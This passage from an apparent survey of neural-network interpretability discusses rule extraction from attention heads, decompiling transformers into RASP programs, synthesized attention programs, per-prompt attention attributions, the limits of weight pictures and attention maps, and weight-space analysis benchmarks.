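Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, include this competition in their rules. They also replace tokens with features, which makes the approach applicable to later layers. One sparse autoencoder provides the features that enter a head, and a second provides the features of its output. Two scores connect them:

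attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here d_q is the direction of a feature at the current token, d_k is the direction of a feature at an earlier token, and u is the direction along which the second autoencoder measures the output feature. The head's attention to an earlier token depends on the sum of the attention scores for all feature pairs, each multiplied by the activations of both features in the pair.

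The scores lead to three types of rule, which Friedman and colleagues illustrate with languages in Canada:

- A skip-gram rule has a high attention score and a positive value score. If a Canadian city occurs earlier and the current word is "speak", the output feature for "English" becomes active.
- An absence rule has a high attention score and a negative value score. If "Montreal" occurs earlier, it suppresses the feature for "English".
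- A counting rule depends on how often a pattern occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another pattern.

The key in the numerical example follows a skip-gram rule, the distractor follows an absence rule, and the threshold of 3.7 keys per distractor is a counting rule. Depending on the scores, the same head can respond to whether a key is present or to how many there are. Without a distractor, one key gives 0.88 and four give 0.97, so repetition hardly matters. If the key's attention score were −2 instead of 2, one key would give 0.12 and four would give 0.35, which is much closer to a count. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One feature in its first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

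The number of possible rules is enormous. The first autoencoder has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues therefore keep only the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways:

- The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score. Beyond the trained features, it needs no text.
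- The gradient-based ranking measures how much the output feature's activation would change, on a small set of texts, if the attention score of a pair changed slightly. A pair that never occurs in these texts gets no credit, however large its weights.

Some features need only one rule. The highest-scoring pair for one first-layer feature, "If" followed later by "then", explains most of its behaviour. Another first-layer feature, which responds to texts about cars, needs a longer list of rules that pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" earlier in the text with words such as "cruise" or "seat" at the current position. The list is still easy to read because a single match is enough, so readers don't have to work out how the rules interact.

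First-layer rules are easy to read because their features correspond to tokens. In later layers, the features are the results of earlier attention and MLP layers. A full description would have to substitute the earlier rules into the later ones, so it would grow as it does when rules are chained in ordinary networks. Friedman and colleagues can only ignore the MLPs or describe the features by example.

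### How well the rules predict GPT-2's features

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen output features from each attention head in GPT-2 small. The rules predict that a feature is active if at least one of the selected pairs is present. They tested each feature on the texts that activated it most and an equal number of randomly chosen texts where its activation was zero.

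Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Part of that difference may be artificial, because Friedman and colleagues set precision to 1 for any rule set that never predicts an activation, including a short list that misses every real one.

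Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, although they do not say what score counts as "well". Half of the test texts are positive, so the description "always active" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. A good rule set should clearly exceed that. The scores were lower in later layers, which also needed more rules. The heads there may compute more complicated things, but Friedman and colleagues suggest that the features may also be a poor way to describe those layers.

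Testing the rules only on strong activations and inactive texts makes them look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose the rules correctly predict 90% of a feature's activations and wrongly predict activation on 5% of the texts where it is inactive. On a balanced test, their precision is 95%. If the feature is active at only 1% of positions in ordinary text, the same error rates give a precision of 15%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall, since random inactive texts seldom resemble the active ones. They also left out weak activations, which the rules might predict less well.

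A random sample of inactive texts will rarely contain the cases that matter for absence rules. For example, one first-layer feature normally becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "://" is followed by "com". It is active for a CNBC address but not for "http://twitter.com". The token "twitter" has a slightly higher attention score than "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079), but its value score is close to zero (−0.007 compared with 0.119). As in the numerical example, the distractor seems to work mainly by taking attention away from the other token. A skip-gram rule wrongly predicts that the feature is active for the Twitter address.

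Friedman and colleagues variously report such distractors for over a fourth of features in the first layer, over a third of skip-gram features, also in the first layer, and a majority of skip-gram features. A breakdown by layer in their appendix resolves most of the conflict. It shows that distractors become more common in later layers, so the majority could refer to the whole model. The two lower figures are compatible, since any share above a third is also above a fourth.

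All these figures count features that have a distractor in the weights, whether or not it often suppresses them. With 24,576 candidates, the search may find distractors that rarely occur alongside the key or that are interference weights. However, it requires a negative value score, so it misses distractors that only take attention away. In the numerical example, a distractor with a value of +0.05 would reduce the output from 0.88 to 0.16 but would not count.

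Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active in these texts on average. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also inserted one to four copies of the distractor at the beginning of texts that matched the rule, and the activation fell further with each copy. Any extra word takes some attention from the key, so a comparison with neutral words would have made the result stronger, but they don't describe one.

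The rules also assume that the feature that attracts attention determines the output, which is often false. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, while its output depends on whether that token is an adjective. Position then controls the attention and part of speech controls the value, so no single pair describes the head.

### Turning a whole transformer into a program

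Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from an exact description and simplify it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their version, D-RASP, has four main operations:

- "Select" compares variables at two positions and returns attention scores.
- "Aggregate" applies the softmax to these scores and averages a variable over the text.
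- An element-wise operation does the work of an MLP at each position.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The program starts with one variable for the token and one for the position. A head in the first layer can compare either variable at the current position with either variable at an earlier one, so its attention score is the sum of four "select" lines. The head then averages each variable, creating two new ones. Repeating this for every head and layer gives each path through the network its own variable. The variables keep readable dimensions, such as one entry per token in the vocabulary, even if the network's own vectors have no readable axes.

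The translated program gives the same output as the transformer for every input if one assumption about layer normalisation holds exactly. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, so the scaling changes with the input. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation without changing what the model does.

As with exact trees for ReLU networks, the exact description is far too large to read. For a transformer with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers. Each head needs a "select" line for every pair of variables available to it. The resulting program has 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one.

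Huang and colleagues therefore remove most of the program. They attach an adjustable gate to each component and train as many gates as possible to close while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune large groups of lines and expand only what remains. They then try to replace the learned matrices with simple operations, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one position earlier". If no simple operation works, they look for a sparse matrix of whole numbers or inspect what the operation does on sample inputs.

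A program must match the original model on at least 90% of test inputs to be accepted, and the shortest accepted program is then chosen. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position the model was trained to predict. This is stricter than requiring agreement on 90% of tokens. If an answer has 50 tokens and disagreements are independent, the program has to agree on about 99.8% of tokens. An accepted program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten, so it is not necessarily an exact translation of the model.

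For the task of finding the most frequent token in a text, both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program shrink to three lines. The three-line program describes the entire model as a counting rule. It averages the token variable over the whole text to get each token's frequency, then applies a softmax to these frequencies.

Another program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23:

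1. At every position, the program stores the previous token. The position of 6 stores 23, and the position of 9 stores 6.
2. It looks for a position whose stored token equals the current token. The current token is 23, so it finds the position of 6.
3. It outputs the token at that position, which is 6.

Separate settings for the marker tokens make the copy start with 14 and end after 9. Researchers had already found this two-step mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. Here the method produced it automatically, and the program applies to lists of different lengths. An ordinary diagram of the important connections would need a link from the answer to every place where 23 could occur.

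Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Their main finding is that the method finds programs mostly for models that also work on the longer inputs. On 11 algorithmic tasks, it succeeded for all of the listed models that generalised in this way and none of the others. The failures included models trained on addition and on parity (deciding whether a text contains an even number of 1s). It's plausible that no short program describes a model that has learned a separate shortcut for each length.

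Fourteen models generalised on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, but the method extracted programs from only nine. The other five had perfect accuracy at every tested length, but extraction failed because the constant for layer normalisation did not work. One of these five had learned to recognise correctly nested brackets up to a depth of three. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, where the programs compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a similar short program almost certainly exists for depth three. Failure to extract a program is therefore weak evidence that a model has no simple algorithm.

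Retraining the same model can also change whether it yields a program. On a task of copying lists with unique pairs of neighbouring tokens, all ten retrained models generalised, but only seven yielded programs. On a task with several interleaved sequences, none of the ten generalised, yet two yielded programs.

Some failures remain even when the comparison is restricted to lengths that the models handle well. Huang and colleagues tried this with six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. Three became readable, while the other three still had nearly zero agreement with their simplified versions. A model can therefore be almost perfect on its training lengths and still depend on something that this method cannot simplify.

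Each of these models has at most four layers and solves a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to store a great deal of knowledge about grammar and the world. They think language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, but they have not tested this.

### Programs written by a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, apply programs to larger models by describing one head at a time and settling for an approximation. Their method is pedagogical, so it does not use the head's weights:

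1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record the head's attention weights.
2. List the strongest 2.5% of these weights as pairs of tokens in a prompt for another language model.
3. Ask that language model for a Python function that takes only the text and returns a full table of attention weights.
4. Show the language model where its function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
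5. Keep whichever version fits better on new texts.

The programs cover 1,664 attention heads in four models and cost about $150 in total to produce. They can use standard tools for analysing grammar, so a program might attend to the previous word, the first token or the verb that a noun belongs to.

To compare a head's attention table A with a program's table B, Hayes and colleagues use a version of intersection over union for graded values:

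IoU = Σ min(A_ij, B_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, B_ij)

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the program gives the first token a weight of 1 and the others 0. The smaller of the two weights for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Because each row of weights adds up to 1, an IoU of 0.70 means about 82% of the program's attention matches the head's.

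For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. The table shows the average IoU from Hayes and colleagues' appendix.

| | Program written for the head | Best program in the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In their main text, Hayes and colleagues report higher averages for the best programs, 0.69 for GPT-2 small and 0.74 for TinyLlama, as well as 0.79 for Llama-3B. The lower figures are probably safer to use, since they match the improvements of 0.15 and 0.39 that the main text also reports. Hayes and colleagues infer that heads in larger models are easier to describe, but in their appendix they describe the scores for Llama-3B as generally moderate and contrast them with the closer matches in GPT-2.

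A program can have a high IoU and still miss what a head does. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, often as a default when they have nothing to contribute. Suppose a head always puts 85% of its attention there and 15% on the one word that matters. The program "attend to the first token" has an IoU of 0.74 but misses the head's attention to that word. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with random and uniform attention, which score much lower. A program that always attends to the first token would have been a more demanding baseline, because programs of this type are the best fit for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

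They also tested whether the programs' output can substitute for the heads' attention weights in the running model, beginning with the heads that had the highest IoU. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks did not drop significantly until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points would be hard to detect. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, is a more sensitive measure. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised it by 16% in the best case.

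Replacing heads without losing accuracy does not prove that the programs are right, because the model may not need those heads. Hayes and colleagues checked this by deleting the same heads instead. On the benchmarks, deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly half the heads were removed in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the 30–40% figure is therefore weak evidence for the programs. Perplexity gives better evidence, since programs did better than deletion at every tested level in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, and in TinyLlama once more than about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Giving heads programs of the wrong type was far worse than deletion, raising perplexity by over 1,000% after the first 5–10% of heads were replaced.

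Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial share of heads have an IoU below 0.60, and they attribute to these heads most of the accuracy lost when they replace more than 40% of heads with programs. The programs fit worst for BERT, an older model in which tokens can attend to later as well as earlier ones. In GPT-2 small, they tend to fit heads in earlier layers worse than those in later layers. Friedman and colleagues found the reverse for skip-gram rules, but the two results don't conflict, because those rules predict which features a head produces, while the programs predict where it attends. Even a program that predicted attention perfectly would leave the head's output unexplained, since the replacement keeps the original value and output matrices.

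### Explaining attention on a single prompt

Short programs that use only the text probably can't reproduce every attention pattern. For example, if a head attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the program would have to work out the answer. A rule that uses the model's features can be much shorter if the model has already computed a feature for "correct answer".

Anthropic's researchers found such a case in Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They use the same breakdown into pairs of features as Friedman and colleagues, but apply it to one prompt at a time. For a current token and an earlier token, the attention score is

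score = Σ_q Σ_k f_q f_k (d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k) + bias and error terms

where f_q and f_k are the activations of the two features on this prompt. The terms, called query-key attributions, add up to the head's actual score before the softmax. Sorting them by size shows which pairs of features contributed most. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between two features, so that they can find the heads worth examining.

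In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carried "B" to the answer gave high attention scores to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of each score came from a constant term, which makes the heads favour correct answers on any prompt, and part came from features that indicate a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. This intervention is stronger evidence than a close match between attention patterns, because it tests whether the proposed reason affects the answer.

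The induction mechanism is also more complicated in a large model than Huang and colleagues' three steps. Given a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that produce this prediction respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the input to these heads' attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

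In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two pairs of features raise the score for "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matches two features for the names of aunts and uncles. A skip-gram rule with only one pair would therefore be incomplete.

These attributions explain why a token has a certain score, but how much attention the token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the numerical example, the key has a score of 2 with or without the distractor. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate attributions for the competing tokens, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. An explanation of one prompt does not show how often the same pair of features matters in other prompts. The researchers also do not expect a head to have only the role they observed.

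Kamath and colleagues found signs of a more general rule in one case. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group attends if they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". This suggests the rule "if the properties of the two tokens agree, then attend". The weights give this some support, since interactions between features tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second, but Kamath and colleagues have not yet established which properties the heads can compare.

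## What pictures of weights can and cannot show

In an attention head, the word "weights" can refer to two kinds of numbers. The learned parameters, such as the entries of W_Q and W_V, stay the same for every input after training. The attention weights are activations, which the head recomputes for each text. A picture of the parameters therefore applies to all inputs but does not show what happens on any particular one. An attention map shows what happened on one text, and the map for the next text may be completely different.

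### Common pictures of parameters

A heat map shows a weight matrix as a grid of coloured cells, usually with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each input. A Hinton diagram draws each weight as a square, with the area showing the weight's size and white or black showing its sign. If a neuron reads the pixels of an image directly, its weights can also be drawn as an image, called a first-layer filter. Frosst and Hinton's pictures of soft-tree nodes are of this type. A network diagram draws neurons as dots and weights as lines, with thicker lines for larger weights and often a different colour for each sign.

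A heat map of Craven's threshold neuron would show one row with the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The fourth input never has an effect, because its weight is exactly zero, and turning on the fifth never switches the neuron on, because its weight is negative. But heat maps usually leave out the bias, so the picture doesn't show when the neuron is on. Changing the bias from −9 to −13 would reduce the number of input combinations that switch it on from eight to two without changing the heat map.

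Pictures of weights show less about deeper networks than about shallow ones. A zero weight still means there is no direct connection, and an input whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect. A weight's sign describes only its effect on the next unit, because a negative weight in the following layer reverses that effect.

A weight's size is harder to interpret than its sign. A hundred weights of 0.1 on inputs of 1 contribute 10, twice as much as a single weight of 5, but they are almost invisible on a colour scale that runs up to 5. Towell and Shavlik traced most of their rules' errors to small weights of this kind. The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input, so a weight of 0.002 per gram is the same as 2 per kilogram.

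Network diagrams quickly become crowded, so researchers have also summarized the weights as one number per input. Garson's 1991 measure calculates each input's share of the weight arriving at every hidden neuron, ignoring signs, and combines these shares across the hidden neurons. Olden's later measure keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights on each path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, then adds up the products.

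A small example shows how both can go wrong. In the two networks below, x feeds two ReLU neurons and z feeds a third, and every weight is +1 or −1:

- Network A computes relu(x) − relu(x) + relu(z), so x has no effect.
- Network B computes relu(x) + relu(−x) + relu(z), which equals |x| + relu(z), so x does have an effect.

Garson's measure gives x two thirds of the total importance in both networks, which is wrong for A. Olden's measure gives x zero importance in both, which is wrong for B. Neither measure accounts for which neurons are active for which inputs.

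Visible structure is easiest to interpret in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a pixel or a named input. Even there, any pattern has to be compared with a baseline. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as plain text. In one test, Ahmed had scrambled the values within each layer. The language model still concluded that the network had learned from natural colour photographs, citing large differences between the colour channels of some first-layer filters. Three of the 16 filters had such a difference in the trained network and two of 16 had one in the scrambled network, so these differences were hardly evidence of what the network had learned from.

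Some of the structure in a picture of weights may not come from training. In one of Ahmed's networks, trained on only 2,400 photographs of fast food, 95.8% of the first-layer weights were still within the range from which the software had drawn their random starting values. A picture of that layer could show mostly the starting values.

### Different weights for the same function

Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes every number in the picture but not what the network computes:

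| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 0.3, −0.2 | 3, −2 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Activation when both inputs are 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

This works for every input because, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, relu(cz) = c · relu(z) for any positive c. It would not work for a logistic neuron, whose output cannot exceed 1. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule. Each hidden neuron v can have its own positive factor λ_v, with the factors of the network's inputs and outputs fixed at 1. The weight from neuron u to neuron v and the bias of v then become

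w′ = (λ_v / λ_u) w and b′ = λ_v b

Any hidden neuron can therefore be made the brightest or the faintest row in a heat map of its layer's weights without changing the network's function.

The order of the rows is arbitrary too. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections does not change the output, so blocks and stripes in a heat map may come from how someone ordered the neurons. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, note that every ReLU network allows both rescaling and reordering. For some networks these are the only changes that preserve the function, but others allow more. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of two ReLU networks that compute the same function, although a diagram of one would show a single hidden layer and a diagram of the other would show two.

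Networks without activation functions leave much more freedom in the choice of weights. A linear network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂W₁x, and replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix Q. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that had to place items in a hierarchy. Its weights were chosen to solve the task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. If the weights also have to be as small as possible, there is less freedom, and the training data determine how similar the hidden activations for any two inputs are, although the individual weights can still differ between solutions.

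In practice, researchers don't rescale neurons before drawing their weights. They also often train networks with a penalty on squared weights, which favours the scaling in which a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have roughly the same overall size. Within a network trained this way, the size of a weight may well be a rough guide to its importance. Comparing weights between networks trained with different settings is riskier, because two networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes.

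A simple precaution is to rescale each ReLU neuron before drawing it, so that its incoming weight vector has length 1, and to multiply its outgoing weights by the original length. It also helps to rely on properties that rescaling can't change, namely exact zeros, signs, the ratios between one neuron's incoming weights, and the product of the weights along a path from input to output. Virtual weights are sums of such products, so rescaling doesn't change them either, which is one of their attractions.

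### What a model uses and what is related to the target

A linear classifier has no hidden neurons to rescale, but its weights can still mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first measures the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second measures only the disturbance:

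x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best weights for recovering the signal s from channels x₁ and x₂ are +1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ = s. A picture of these weights shows two of equal size, so a reader might conclude that both channels contain the signal, but the second contains none of it. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

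The irrelevant channel can even have the larger weight. In their second example, the average of x₁ is 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, while the average of x₂ is 0 for both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂, the latter due to chance. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

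Inputs like x₂ are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A model can then predict the disease better by subtracting the normal blood pressure for the patient's age from the patient's measured blood pressure. Such a model will have a nonzero weight for age, although age alone does not predict the disease.

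For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues find which inputs are related to the output by replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. If s and d are independent, this gives a positive number for x₁ and zero for x₂. In their second example, the weights (1, 2) become a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly singles out the first channel. Brain-imaging researchers still use this conversion, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

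The covariances answer a different question from the weights, so they can't replace them. Suppose there is also a third input, x₃ = s + e, where e is unrelated noise. The model already recovers s exactly from the first two inputs, so it has no need for the third:

| Input | Weight | Related to the target? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d | +1 | Yes |
| x₂ = d | −1 | No |
| x₃ = s + e | 0 | Yes |

Changing x₃ does not affect the output, so a reader needs the weights to see what the model computes. The covariances show where the signal is, and they are positive for x₁ and x₃. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the same distinction between influence on a model's decision and a statistical relation to the target.

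Even "the model uses x₂" is ambiguous. Editing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but when the patient's heart beats harder, both channels rise together and the output stays the same. This ambiguity matters when x₂ is something like gender or race, because a nonzero weight might mean that the model treats two groups differently, or that it removes a difference between the groups from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that the same weights have a completely different interpretation if the inputs are independent, so a reader needs to know both the weights and how the inputs are correlated.

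A rule about the module itself avoids part of this problem. "Raising x₂ lowers the output" is true of the classifier in the first example, whatever the data look like, but it doesn't imply that a high x₂ is evidence against the target, which is a claim about the data and is false. The activations that a neuron receives inside a network are often correlated too, so a large negative weight on a feature may only cancel something that another feature also contains.

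### Modules that become visible in a network diagram

A diagram of an ordinary trained network usually looks tangled. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, changed the training so that groups of connected neurons would stand out. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to move an agent around a grid. The agent had to either reach a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding moving obstacles, or walk to the correct key out of two.

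Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on a plane and charged the network for long connections. The penalty for a weight w between two neurons at distance d was proportional to

log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Between neighbouring layers, d ranges from 1 for neurons directly opposite each other to about 1.41 for the most distant ones. The penalty on a weight of 2 is therefore about seven times as large on the longest connection as on the shortest. During training, the program also swapped the positions of neurons whenever this lowered the total penalty. It later deleted all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer and trained the remaining network without the penalty.

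As the penalty increased, the diagrams separated into strands, with the coordinates of objects along one axis grouped with the actions for moving along that axis. The penalty cut the number of parameters by about 90% or more, but it also made the networks perform somewhat worse. When the modules first appeared, success had fallen by 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks and by less than 1% in the key task. The diagrams are clear because training had made these networks readable, so they do not show that ordinary networks contain the same modules.

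Soligo and colleagues detected the modules automatically instead of judging them by eye. They started with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than chance would predict. It tended to split modules between layers, so they merged neighbouring groups as long as this improved the sum of two scores. The first score was isolation, the share of a group's total weight that stays inside the group. The second was agreement with another grouping, based on which neurons were active at the same time. This added evidence from the network's behaviour to the evidence from its weights.

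Soligo and colleagues still did not treat these modules as explained. They write that visualisation relies on subjective assessment and does not scale to larger networks, so they tested each module by changing its parameters. In one test, they set all of a module's parameters to −50 to disable it. They then counted the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes:

| Network | Module | Moves along | Before | After |
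|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | 0 | Forward/backward | 36% | 6% |
| | 1 | Left/right | 43% | 6% |
| | 2 | Up/down | 21% | 6% |
| Keys, strong penalty | 0 | Up/down | 51% | 2% |
| | 1 | Left/right | 49% | 3% |
| Keys, weak penalty | 0 | Up/down | 50% | 5% |
| | 1 | Left/right | 50% | 28% |

Each module clearly matters for one axis, although the last row is less clear. We should expect some of this effect from the wiring alone. A module that controls an axis includes the connections to that axis's actions, and large negative weights on those connections lower the actions' scores whatever the rest of the module computes. The test confirms which actions a module controls but gives little evidence of how the module selects among them.

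A second test, which reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, gives some evidence about the choice itself. In the key network with the strong penalty, the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves was normally 37 to 1. It was 9 to 1 with the module for that axis disabled and 1 to 103 with the module's signs reversed. After the reversal, almost all of the agent's moves were along that axis, and the module still moved the agent but in the wrong direction.

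The diagrams were most useful for the simpler question of whether an input was connected to the rest of the network. They were enough to answer it for a network trained to play Pong because the inputs had names. Strong lines led from the opponent's paddle to the rest of the network. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a good substitute for the ball's. A network that relies on it could fail against an opponent who plays differently, a flaw that other researchers had already found in Pong-playing agents. Soligo and colleagues retrained the network without that input, and it could still win every point.

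### Attention maps

An attention map seems easier to read than a picture of parameters because it connects actual words. Its value as an explanation was controversial in 2019, when many text classifiers had a single attention layer on top of an older type of network. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights largely did not agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes after deleting the word. It also found that shuffling the attention weights, or choosing weights as different as possible from the original ones, often gave nearly the same output.

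Different attention weights can give the same weighted average. If three words have the values 1, 1 and 0, the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an output of 0.9. The weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give the same output, but the attention map now highlights the second word instead of the first.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text after training, which does not show that any single model would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned the assumption that an explanation has to be exclusive, and proposed testing attention weights by using them in a simple diagnostic network. The dispute was partly about what counts as an explanation. An attention map correctly shows where a head took information from, but not whether the prediction depended on it.

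Another problem in language models is that an attention head's behaviour on a few chosen texts may not be typical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing a head's attention across a large and varied collection of texts. They used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had previously studied on narrow tasks.

One of these heads was known for helping the model work out the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On varied text, the same head also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and between the two parts into which the model splits a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. A rule based only on the line-width task would be correct for that task but miss most of what the head does.

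The rule for years was also less complete than it looked. Every example Luger and colleagues looked at was consistent with the head responding to all years from 1000 to 1999, and so were the features that contributed to its attention scores. But when they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by testing the years in order, which they had seen no reason to do from the attention maps.

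By contrast, the earlier description of Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice head was too narrow. None of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also responded to sentiment classification and to dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think it generally finds content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, partly because this description is too vague to test on every example.

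A third head followed a clear pattern on artificial sentences but often not on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one city that did not belong. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. On ordinary text, many of its attention maps did not fit this pattern. For example, it attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a".

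The map did not show the explanation. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied features for Zambia to the position of "a". The third head responded to those features, not to the word. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other African countries was 0.27, so the choice of country clearly mattered, but changing it did not always restore the original attention.

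### Calculations that need only the weights

A network's weights and architecture together determine its output for every possible input, and a program can calculate things from the weights that a person would never see in a heat map. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested how far this goes with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 kinds of task in which a language model has to analyse, repair, build or change a small neural network.

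The main test used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. It received the weights as files and could write programs to analyse them, but it could not train anything. It was also allowed up to 50 runs of the network on inputs of its own choice, so it could sometimes observe behaviour as well as read weights. It did not need to do this in 570 of the 1,218 attempts that it passed. The results depend strongly on what determines the correct answer:

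| What determines the answer | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 69% |

One task in the first group asked when the outputs of a network of counters would repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, but a single run showed only 1,024. In all 20 cases, Astra found the counters in the weights and calculated the answer without running the network. In another task, each ReLU neuron of a network with whole-number weights had been rescaled by an arbitrary factor. Astra recovered whole-number weights from the ratios between the weights, which rescaling doesn't change.

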